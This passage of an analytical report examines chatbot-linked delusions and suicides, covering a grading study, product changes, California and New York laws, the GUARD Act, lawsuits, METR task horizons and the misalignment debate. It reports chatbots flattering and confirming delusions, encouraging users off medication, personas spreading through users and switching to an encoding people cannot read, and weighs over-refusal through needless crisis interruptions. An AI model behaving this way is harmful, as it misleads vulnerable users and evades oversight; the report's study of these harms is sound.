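The grading may have been too harsh, because a model could fail if it suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 but did not repeat the advice at turn 21. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from the same developer as the two best performers. One researcher also graded 80 of the replies, and the two sets of grades agreed closely (kappa 0.93), which makes serious bias towards those two models less likely. The team tested the models through the API, without the instructions, safety software or memory that a product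 like ChatGPT adds, so ordinary users might get better or worse replies.

Peart and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so their results cannot show whether models have improved since the deaths of 2025. They also tested whether a model detects trouble, not whether it confirms a delusion. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, where the user's delusion was explicit, GPT-5.5 confirmed it in fewer than 5% of its replies. The model may have learned to handle explicit delusions, such as a user's claim to be a prophet, without learning to handle hints that emerge over an afternoon, such as a user mentioning that he has stopped sleeping and that his neighbours are acting strangely.

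The developers' written rules might explain part of the gap between the Claude models and the others. Anthropic asks Claude to tell users things they would want to know even if they have not asked, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, prohibits the assistant from overriding what the user has asked for. The researchers suggest testing this explanation by giving one model each instruction in turn. Until someone does, it remains a guess. Both Claude models also responded more weakly to scattered signs.

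### Changes to the products

Companies have changed what their models write, how long people can use them, and who can use them or hears about a crisis.

| What the change affects | Examples | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| The replies | Retraining; removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Better replies in tests; no measure of harm to users |
| The length of use | Break reminders; Character.AI's limits for minors | No published measure of harm known |
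| Who is using it, and who is told | Age prediction; alerts to parents | No published measure of harm known |

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users protested and it soon restored the old model for paying customers. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). Bowen Wan, whose parents allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to give up her epilepsy medicine, died around 12 February.

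Removing GPT-4o took away the model behind many of the best-known cases, but whether this reduced harm depends on what its users did next. Some will have moved to a newer model that agrees with them less, and others to a different company's product. Newer models can show the same problem. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats in their collection too.

**Length of use.** In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It limited them to two hours a day until the ban took effect in late November.

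A ban should prevent more harm than a reminder, because a user can dismiss a reminder with one click. A ban would have kept Sewell Setzer, aged 14, and Juliana Peralta, aged 13, away from the characters they confided in, if Character.AI had recognised them as children and they had not found another app. The case for limiting adults' time is weaker. In the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, those who had used them for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping.

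Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive an alert if OpenAI believes the teenager is in acute distress. In January 2026, the company began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details to apply stricter settings to those who seem to be under 18.

Alerts to parents could have helped in a case like Adam Raine's. OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages, and his parents say they knew nothing. But it did not flag the photograph he sent on his last night. Mathias Habib, 15, died in April 2026, after both features had been introduced. It is not publicly known whether either applied to his account.

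A warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she returned to ChatGPT by opening a second one. Eight months later, according to the authorities, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators had recommended contacting the police and that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part.

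### What California and New York require

Both states' laws apply to companion chatbots, and both concentrate on suicide and on reminding users that they are talking to a machine.

| Subject | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Suicide and self-harm | The company must keep and publish a protocol that includes referring users to crisis services | The company must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
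| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required if a reasonable person could be misled | Required for everyone at the start and every three hours during a continuing interaction |
| Break reminders | Every three hours for users the company knows are minors | None |
| Who can enforce it | People injured by a violation | The state's attorney general |

Neither law requires a chatbot to stop confirming a delusion. Peart and colleagues add that both laws cover only users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a company could comply fully while its chatbot missed scattered signs like those in their study.

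New York's three-hourly notice that a chatbot isn't human would have done little in the known cases. Zane Shamblin's last conversation took about four hours, so he would have seen the notice at the start and again near the end, but nothing suggests that he thought ChatGPT was human. Thongbue Wongbandue might have benefited from the first notice, since he believed he was going to meet a real woman. But the most common delusion in the Human Line Project's reports was that the AI was conscious, which a user can believe while accepting that it isn't human. Jaswant Singh Chail still believed that an angel was speaking to him through his chatbot after it told him that it was a robot.

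A notice that chatbots can flatter users might work better. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a user who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies was much less likely to become certain of something false. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on people in long conversations.

It is also unclear which products the laws cover. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which could describe ChatGPT or Gemini as many people use them. A court may soon have to decide whether the definition covers Gemini. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google, alleging that Gemini helped her plan a suicide, which she did not attempt. One of their claims is under California's law, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Google Sued Over Claims Its School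 AI Fueled Suicide Plot* that the case is now in federal court.

Other states have used SB 243 as a model. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) names Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington among those that introduced similar bills, and reports that technology companies had a large part in drafting many of the bills. Some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. If ChatGPT and Gemini are exempt, these laws won't cover the products involved in most of the recent cases.

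### The GUARD Act

The United States had no federal law governing AI systems in September 2026, according to NPR. Of the proposed bills, the GUARD Act would change the most for companion chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users of any age that they are talking to a machine with no professional qualifications. Senator Hawley's office says in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or others.

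Committee approval is still the bill's last known step. Congress spent the following months on other child-safety bills. The House passed the KIDS Act in June, and another Senate committee advanced four bills in August. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes those four as partly about chatbots. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reports that the Senate left for its pre-election break with the two chambers still disagreeing about how much responsibility to place on companies.

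Civil liberties groups say the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's article *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The act is also limited because its strongest provisions protect children, but Joe Ceccanti, Alexander Taylor, Stein-Erik Soelberg, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks were all adults.

### The lawsuits

No court is known to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a user's delusion, suicide or violence. By September 2026, NPR had counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, but one event can lead to many suits. People affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting had filed 37 by then.

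In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including those of Setzer and Peralta. As a result, no jury will decide what part the characters played in Setzer's and Peralta's deaths.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 private suits against OpenAI, so that one court can handle their shared questions before trial. He paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes the cases brought by Shamblin's parents, Ceccanti's wife and Brooks. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the reinforcement of delusional beliefs among the plaintiffs' main allegations.

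The suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, Soelberg's mother, later joined the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate has sued separately, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss that case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Newer lawsuits vary in how much they concern the reinforcement of delusions. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His case could produce better evidence than most because he is alive and doctors can examine him. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, which would mean it supplied information rather than reinforcing a delusion. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for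 lack of evidence, as Hindustan Times reports in *From murders to suicides*.

Wan's parents note in their complaint that OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, treats copyright as a limit that users cannot override but gives less protection against medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and could have applied one to prescriptions.

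Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Their examples of harm include encouraging paranoia and delusions. A state can often win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused any particular death, so these suits could force changes at OpenAI without settling whether its products caused the harm.

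Google has asked the court to dismiss Joel Gavalas's lawsuit against it, and no ruling on that request is known. The only later step on record is a case management conference set for 2 June 2026, according to AI Law Wiki.

Courts have also issued smaller orders. In a temporary order in April 2026, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman who was suing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Similar orders in other cases could make available the complete logs that relatives and researchers have lacked.

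If a California case reaches a verdict, the jury will probably have to decide whether the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, which is easier to prove than that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot. A jury could find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in a suicide even if the user had been ill for years, so a verdict for the family would not prove that chatbots start mental illness.

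### Could stricter replies hurt the people chatbots help?

Many people use chatbots for support because they can't get it elsewhere, and a chatbot that keeps interrupting them with hotline numbers might drive them away. Peart and colleagues cite a late 2025 poll of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing. About a quarter of these users gave long waits for other help as a reason, and another quarter said they were uncomfortable talking to friends or family.

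Of the users in the poll, 66% found the chatbot beneficial and 20% (roughly 150 people) said it had helped them avoid a possible mental health crisis. But 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% (roughly 65 people) said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

These answers do not establish that chatbots do more good than harm. Respondents can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, some may belong to both groups, and anyone who died could not take part. A user with a delusion might also call the chatbot beneficial because it agrees with him. Still, the poll is a good reason to consider how making chatbots less willing to talk about distress could hurt users.

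Some indirect evidence suggests that a bad response can discourage people from seeking help. Peart and colleagues mention women who stopped seeking help for domestic abuse after their doctors were dismissive or judgmental. They also describe an experiment in which people were less afraid to disclose personal matters when they thought a computer was interviewing them. A chatbot that answers every sad remark with a warning could lose that advantage.

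Even a low rate of false alarms would affect far more people than the safeguards are meant to protect. If a stricter model wrongly interrupted 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that would be 8 million people a week, about 14 times the number OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Most of them would be little affected by a gentle question, but refusing to continue the conversation could deprive some of their only source of support.

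The November 2026 study cannot show how often models interrupt ordinary conversations with needless concern. It recommends that future tests include harmless remarks, such as a mention of one late night, to check whether models that notice scattered distress also do this. Without such a test, Claude Opus 5's high score could come from good judgement, a habit of raising concerns too readily, or both. Experts also disagree on the right balance. When three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies in a study by Jafari and colleagues, their ratings differed widely because some put safety first and others cared more about keeping the person talking.

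The objection is strongest against blunt measures, such as ending a conversation whenever a user mentions suicide. It is weaker against asking a chatbot not to confirm a user's belief that his mother is poisoning him, because a reply can take his fear seriously without agreeing with it. Peart and colleagues also suggest an optional mode in which the chatbot tracks signs of distress across conversations. A user who is already deluded has little reason to turn it on, but someone with bipolar disorder could turn it on while well.

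## Can a system that cannot carry out long tasks do lasting harm through its users?

GPT-4o, the model behind many of the best-known cases, could do very little work unaided. By one common measure, it had a 50% chance of finishing a programming task that takes a skilled person about six minutes. Yet Allan Brooks spent three weeks working with ChatGPT on a discovery that did not exist. The model's inability to carry out long tasks did not protect him, because he kept the work going himself. Some writers go further and treat such cases as evidence that developers cannot control their systems, but that claim is harder to defend.

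### How METR measures task horizon

A model's *task horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes unaided at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The method has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
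2. The model, connected to tools that let it work on a computer, attempts each task about six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 6 minutes and *b* is 1 (an invented value), the model has a 9% chance of completing a one-hour task. For a 167-hour task (one working month), the chance is about 0.06%.

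In January 2026 METR (2026) published four estimates for GPT-4o, from two sets of tasks and two programs for running the tests.

| Set of tasks | Test program | GPT-4o's 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | Vivaria | 9.2 minutes | 4.2–18.1 |
| Original, 170 tasks | Inspect | 6.0 minutes | 2.8–12.4 |
| Newer, 228 tasks | Vivaria | 6 minutes | 3–12 |
| Newer, 228 tasks | Inspect | 5 minutes | 3–10 |

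METR corrected a statistical mistake that March, so the exact values may have shifted.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and that a model usually finishes several times faster than a person when it succeeds. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade. In a separate METR post (2026) on the limits of the measure, one main author writes that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that no task in the collection involves several turns of conversation with a person. GPT-4o's six-minute horizon is therefore not direct evidence of how it affects someone who talks to it for a month.

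### Three weeks of work, one reply at a time

Brooks's 300 hours come to almost two working months, or 3,000 times GPT-4o's horizon, but this ratio compares the time a person spent with the difficulty of a task. ChatGPT stopped after each reply until Brooks sent his next message, so it never carried out a 300-hour task.

METR makes a similar distinction when it explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But a thousand people could solve those problems separately, whereas each of ChatGPT's replies built on the ones before it. The project held together partly because ChatGPT had the transcript in its context window, and partly because Brooks came back every day, decided what to ask next and sent the warnings to government agencies.

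ChatGPT also did not have to do the work well. A model passes one of METR's tasks only if its result is correct, and ChatGPT failed by that standard because the theory was worthless. Brooks continued because ChatGPT told him the project was succeeding. A model better at mathematics might have found the error in the first hour.

On the newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, roughly 40 times GPT-4o's, yet GPT-4o was more harmful in the simulated conversations by Kirgis and colleagues. Someone who assumed that the model with the shorter task horizon was safer for a person like Brooks would therefore have chosen the wrong one. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and a longer horizon brings dangers of its own.

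### The argument in steps

1. Many lasting harms need a persistent agent, someone who remembers a project, returns to it after interruptions and takes the next step.
2. A model with a horizon of a few minutes cannot reliably do this alone.
3. A person can, if he believes the project matters.
4. A chatbot can create or sustain that belief through short replies, each of them easy to write.
5. A short task horizon therefore sets no upper limit on how long the harm lasts or how severe it becomes.

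The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Experiments show that a short chat can influence small acts such as signing a petition, but the evidence for drastic acts comes from individual cases. Brooks's case is the most useful because his log is nearly complete and he had no history of mental illness.

One genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a weak model can do only brief or minor harm, even if such cases are rare. Some harm does not even need a persistent agent. Thongbue Wongbandue set out on his last journey after exchanging about a thousand words with a chatbot.

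### Does the chatbot need a goal of its own?

No known case shows a chatbot pursuing its own goal over weeks. The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas comes closest, because his father alleges that Gemini gave him a mission. But a model could produce a mission just by continuing a story about spies and a captive wife.

The argument does not depend on such a goal. A gambler can lose his savings to a slot machine over several months, even though the machine has no plan to take them. But the objection does narrow the kind of harm to expect. Without a goal, a weak model won't consistently steer users towards a particular result, so it is much more likely to lead them in random directions than to use them for a purpose.

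*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay by Adele Lopez, presents the most detailed evidence of something closer to a purpose. Lopez searched hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that became common in April 2025. A user, nearly always of GPT-4o, announces that an AI persona has "awakened", posts long manifestos on its behalf, then starts a project, such as a forum, a campaign for AI rights, or a collection of prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas" because spirals are a constant theme. Some users pasted messages back and forth between two personas, and in one exchange the personas switched to an encoding that people cannot read without decoding it.

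Here the division of labour is unusually clear, because the user carries the persona into the next chat, or into another company's product.

Lopez thinks the personas are probably not using people deliberately in most cases. A persona that happens to make its users spread it will become more common, just as a parasite can spread without intending to. Most users in these accounts did not become psychotic, and Lopez thinks some of the relationships did the user no harm.

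A comment below the essay objects that it describes the texts closely but hardly mentions what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in danger has an obvious reason to post on its behalf, which the commenter calls misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host has good motives. The commenter's explanation is more useful because it identifies the belief the user would have to give up in order to stop, which is that the persona is conscious. It also fits the third step of the argument without attributing aims to the model.

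The evidence for a common purpose is weak. Lopez found few transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a prompt designed to produce such a persona. People who share prompts will get similar personas. The later essay *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. One possible test is whether the prompts that spread best become more common even when users like them less. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* would extend the term to systems that use people to pursue a machine's goals, but nobody has shown that these chatbots had any goals.

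### Rare harm and vulnerable people

The people affected may be few. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article, makes this point and quotes Joseph Pierre, one of the San Francisco psychiatrists who reported the case of the woman looking for her dead brother. He considers troubling cases rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though not confined to them. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, roughly estimates that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people are affected each year, depending on how strictly one defines the condition. At those rates, 8,000 to 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be affected each year.

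A low rate of such cases limits the total harm but not the harm in each case. The harm can also fall on people who did not choose to use a chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, though he had been in trouble for years before ChatGPT existed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the point about vulnerability in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They imagine a man called John who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful, but does it to his friends anyway. His friends' vulnerability would not excuse him. This is a good argument that John is to blame, but it does not show that he made his friends worse, since they might have become just as ill without him. Yudkowsky and Soares add that many of the affected users had no history of mental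 illness, but their evidence comes from press stories, which often lack a medical history.

### Separate acts, one model

The users did not act together either, so their crises were not an organised threat. Brooks wrote to security agencies, Eugene Torres changed his medication, and Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow.

Harms to different users can still have a common source. When a company changes a model, the change reaches all its users within days, so thousands of people who never meet can receive the same bad advice, more than one human flatterer could reach.

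The nearest thing to joint action was the protest that persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o in August 2025. Lopez says the model inspired the campaign and suspects this was more than luck. A simpler explanation is that people liked GPT-4o and complained when they lost it, as customers do with other products. OpenAI removed it for good six months later, so the protest only delayed the decision. Even so, a company may find a harmful model harder to withdraw if many users love it.

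### Misalignment or a faulty product?

Yudkowsky and Soares read the cases as evidence that chatbots are *misaligned*, meaning that they behave in ways that conflict with what their developers or users want. They argue that chatbots can explain why encouraging a delusion is wrong but do it anyway, and that the chatbots continued for months while developers tried to stop them. In their view, developers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose exactly what they get. They also point out that the problem affected more than one company's chatbots. Gemini rejected Brooks's theory, but New York Times journalists later found that it could be drawn into a similar delusion.

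*Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots* (Milmo, 2025) reports that Soares made the same argument about Adam Raine. He said the chatbot's creators had not intended its behaviour, and he treated the case as a warning about superintelligent AI. Adam's parents argue nearly the opposite. In their lawsuit, quoted in *Friend or Tool?* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights), they claim that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed.

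OpenAI's account of the failed April 2025 update partly supports both. The company chose to reward replies that users liked, but it got more flattery than it wanted and withdrew the update. Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, offers a more ordinary explanation: software often has to take people at their word to be useful. For example, a chatbot giving recipes should believe a user who mentions a nut allergy, without demanding proof. On this view, a chatbot that agrees with a delusion is applying a useful habit where it does damage, which is a serious fault but not a sign of alien motives.

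One finding favours Yudkowsky and Soares. In the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, a small model rated the user's distress as severe and still continued with the delusional story, so a failure to detect the distress does not explain its behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is hard to test with these cases. They expected companies to reduce the behaviour with patches, and cite OpenAI's claim that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in its tests of GPT-5. A lack of improvement cannot be strong evidence for the theory if improvement is not evidence against it. A better test would be whether new kinds of unintended behaviour keep appearing after developers fix the old ones.

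They also concede that the chatbots were not strategic. When ChatGPT had a hedge fund manager under its influence, for example, it did not try to get him to pay vulnerable people to use it more.

Loss of control need not involve a strategic machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through small advances in AI, without any sudden takeover. They are concerned with whole societies, though, and a few thousand people with false beliefs would not be an example of gradual disempowerment. "Product failure" describes the known cases better than "loss of control", because OpenAI could still change or withdraw its models. The argument about task horizon holds under either description, since a faulty product can also do severe harm through its users.

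### What else a risk assessment would have to measure

Task horizon is still useful for judging what a model could do alone, but an assessment of what it could do through people would have to follow users over repeated conversations.

| Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Does belief change? | Confidence in a harmless false theory before, during and after a month of use |
| Does the user act on it? | Time, money and messages that users commit outside the chat, compared with a randomly chosen control group |
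| Who keeps the project going? | How often the chatbot proposes the next step or revives a project that the user has dropped |
| Can the user get out? | How often the chatbot corrects the belief when the user asks for a check late in the conversation |
| Does the effect last? | Beliefs and behaviour several months after use stops |

Averages could hide rare cases of serious harm. According to METR's post on the limits of task horizon, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths. A similar calculation applies to studies of users. If researchers follow *n* users and see no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 300 users, they could rule out only rates above 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 users, roughly 13 times as many as took part in the UK trial of personal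 advice.

Only the companies can easily follow that many people for months. To see a belief grow over weeks, a company would have to link each user's conversations, which Sharma and colleagues did not do, and protect some of the most private writing its users produce.
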